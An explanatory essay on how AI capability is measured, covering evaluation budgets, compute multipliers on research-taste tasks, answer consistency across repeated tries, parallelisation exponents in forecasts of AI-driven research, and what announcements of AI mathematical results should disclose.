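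An agent's costs depend on engineering as well as the model's ability. When Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change that let their agent's software reuse text it had already processed, costs fell about fivefold and measured performance stayed the same. The saving does not show that the model became more capable.

AI developers have their own rules for testing models before a risk decision, which try to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic's 2024 policy asked its testers to account for the resources of realistic attackers. Both rules aim to measure what a model can do with a large budget, but neither sets that budget in dollars, so two honest teams could follow the same rule and reach different conclusions.

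### Choosing experiments efficiently

A system with a large budget can succeed despite poor judgement, because it can try everything instead of choosing well. TasteVal fixes the budget for experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test acts as a "Researcher" that describes experiments in words. A separate "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single AI chip. The Researcher gets up to 40 hours of chip time and can run only one experiment at a time.

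Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits. They used the best human attempt at each task to calculate a compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored people because it set the best human attempt against an average of the model's six runs. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

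Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

Both trends are possible because additional experiments often bring diminishing gains. If scores rose with the fifth root of effective computing time, a researcher would need 32 times as much computing time to double the score. Doubling efficiency every three months would then double the score every 15 months. Recent models have therefore improved far more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their results are.

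Even TasteVal limits only part of the budget, because it doesn't limit how much the Researcher thinks between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer before going idle, its total cost rose by 53% and its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range for efficiency includes no improvement. The model wrote down predictions before experiments and set conditions for stopping them early, so some of what looks like good taste may come from more thinking.

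The tasks also have fast, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half. They found no wholly new method among 540 of the models' final submissions, but the human experts didn't invent one either.

Another test suggests that models judge research less well when no experiment can quickly settle the question. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

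### Right once and right every time

A search for a proof needs only one success, but someone who relies on an AI for routine work needs it to succeed every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools. From the results, they estimated the chance for each family that at least one of 16 answers (four per variant) is right, and the chance that all 16 are.

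| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

These models are nearly equal in the third column but range from 26% to 92% in the last. A company that reported only the best of many attempts would hide almost all of this difference.

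If Astra's mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. Four tries at the same question raise its score by 0.1 percentage points, so trying again rarely helps when Astra fails. Luna gains more than ten points from four tries because it often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next.

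Which model scores higher may also depend on the number of tries. Astra beats GPT-6.2 Sol on a single try, 97.8% to 97.3%, but Sol leads when the best of four tries counts, 98.4% to 97.9%. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

More computing can make a model more consistent, as well as help it produce an occasional brilliant answer. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking effort from low to high increased its chance of answering every question in a family correctly from 63.1% to 80.5%. The gain was 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only three on questions about images.

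The exam results from Kelly and colleagues are evidence that models with high scores on one try can differ widely in consistency. They don't show that these models are less reliable than people. One person answering once got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than several of the models, and all four human testers agreed on the right answer for only 86 of the 136. Kelly and colleagues had also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

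### What more workers add to research

Forecasters need to know how much faster AI research would go if a company had 10,000 automated researchers instead of one. Many models of AI progress use a simple rule in which the output of *L* workers is proportional to

L^λ

If the exponent λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the output. A lower value represents the parallelisation penalty, the output lost when workers duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other. With a λ of 0.4, 10,000 workers produce about 40 times as much as one.

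| λ | Output of 100 workers | Output of 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 251 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

These figures are about the pace of research in a whole field, so they don't mean that 10,000 agents were 40 times as likely as one to solve Navier–Stokes.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a λ of 0.6. They multiply it by 0.5 because they attribute half of the progress in AI software to thinking and half to computing power for experiments. The result is 0.3, so doubling the researchers without adding chips speeds up progress by about 23%. Their range for this combined figure is 0.15 to 0.6. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate research, applies an exponent of about 0.5 to coding work. *Risk Ceilings and Development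 Deadlines* (2026) applies an exponent of one half to computing power rather than workers, so quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

The evidence for all these values is thin. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for theirs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows any value above 0 and up to 1.

A single exponent may also be the wrong description. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that only so many researchers can do useful work at any given time, though better tools for coordinating them can raise that limit. The usual rule, he points out, implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes. But no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test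 each improvement before starting the next.

Amdahl's law leads to a similar conclusion. If 95% of a job can run in parallel, 100 agents finish it about 17 times as fast as one, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.61. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 adds so little speed that the equivalent λ over that range is about 0.04. An exponent that fits small teams could therefore badly overstate what very large ones can do.

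Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. The same kind of experiment would help researchers interpret the Navier–Stokes result.

Better researchers could matter more than additional ones. In the AI Futures Model, improvements in AI's research judgement can speed up the next round of improvements. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of the recent growth rate into the model, the chance that such improvements alone would lead to faster and faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. The model's median date for AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that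 a trend measured on eight small tasks will continue and apply to research at the largest companies.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more cautious. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The actual gain has been about 9%, although it appears to be growing. Both numbers are rough because they found no public data on how much computing AI companies use to run models for research.

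### Did AI speed up Google DeepMind?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

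In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both statements can be true, because AI can do a large share of the work without raising the pace if each improvement takes more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between a technology that contributes to its own improvement and one whose improvement accelerates. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements.

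The October report and the November remark are harder to reconcile on the causes of recent gains, because the October report credited computing and organisation for Argon's unusually high score. On the question of pace, the October report deserves more weight because it came with measurements, and because a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to play down what AI has done for it. An updated index would make the November remark much more useful.

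### How forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis missed

Just before Levent Alpöge announced his proof with Claude, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected someone to resolve the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. In July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so an active forecaster would probably have named an earlier year, though not 2026.

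Claude's forecast, a 0.05% chance within 40 days, was further off. At that rate, it would take about 150 years for a solution to become more likely than not. Metaculus showed a median of roughly nine years, which implies a chance of about 0.8% over the same 40 days. Claude also called any forecast above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

Low forecasts had some historical support. Binder calculates that between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of the most-discussed open problems each year, or 0.1% every 40 days. Claude's forecast was even lower. Since May 2026, the yearly rate has been between 38% and 95%, depending on how famous the problems are, which gives an average problem a 4% to 10% chance of being solved in 40 days. Binder calculated these recent rates afterwards and counted the Riemann hypothesis among the solved problems, so nobody could have used them exactly in October. But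 by then OpenAI had published hundreds of results, including one about the zeta function, and a forecaster who still relied on the old rate was ignoring a great deal of evidence.

Claude made another mistake, which it recognised later. It didn't consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

Forecasts rose sharply after the proof. On one prediction market, the chance of resolving the P versus NP problem before 2028 went from 5% to above 50% in a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks the market's estimate was too low before the proof and rose too far afterwards.

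Even a correct forecast on such a market would say little about what AI can do alone or cheaply, because the question allows any budget and any amount of human help. Three questions about the same problem would be more informative:

- Will anyone resolve it by the end of 2027, by any means?
- Will an AI resolve it by then with no mathematical help from people after the first prompt, at any cost?
- Will a publicly available AI resolve it by then from the problem statement alone, for at most $1,000 at public prices, in one of ten registered attempts?

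The Riemann proof would count for the first kind of question but not for the second, because Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting. The third limits the number of attempts because 10,000 people who each spend $1,000 are together running a $10 million search. All three also need to specify what counts as a resolution, such as a Lean proof of a statement mathematicians agreed on in advance.

### What an announcement should disclose

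Readers need similar details to interpret a result after it appears. For the October release, for example, OpenAI disclosed more about the success rate than companies often do, but still left large gaps.

| What readers need | What they have for the October release |
|---|---|
| The system, including its tools and any change of model during the work | an unreleased model, which outsiders can't rerun |
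| The number of problems, attempts at each and agent groups | about 4,000 problems, but not the number of attempts at each |
| The full budget, including failures and checking | an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, but no figure for failures |
| What the agents shared | one agent for almost every result, but no clear account of whether later agents saw earlier results |
| What people contributed, including prompts and later messages | one prompt for almost every result, with ten of the prompts published |
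| How someone checked the result | complete Lean proofs for 42% of results, by the count of Leech and colleagues, and other review for the rest |

From this information, a reader can conclude that the model solved many open problems at a low average cost per success. The reader can't tell how the model's success rate changes with the number of attempts, because the rate of about 9% could come from one attempt per problem or from several. The largest gap is that the zeta-function result has no published budget of its own.

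The number of attempts at each problem would help most, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing how the model works.
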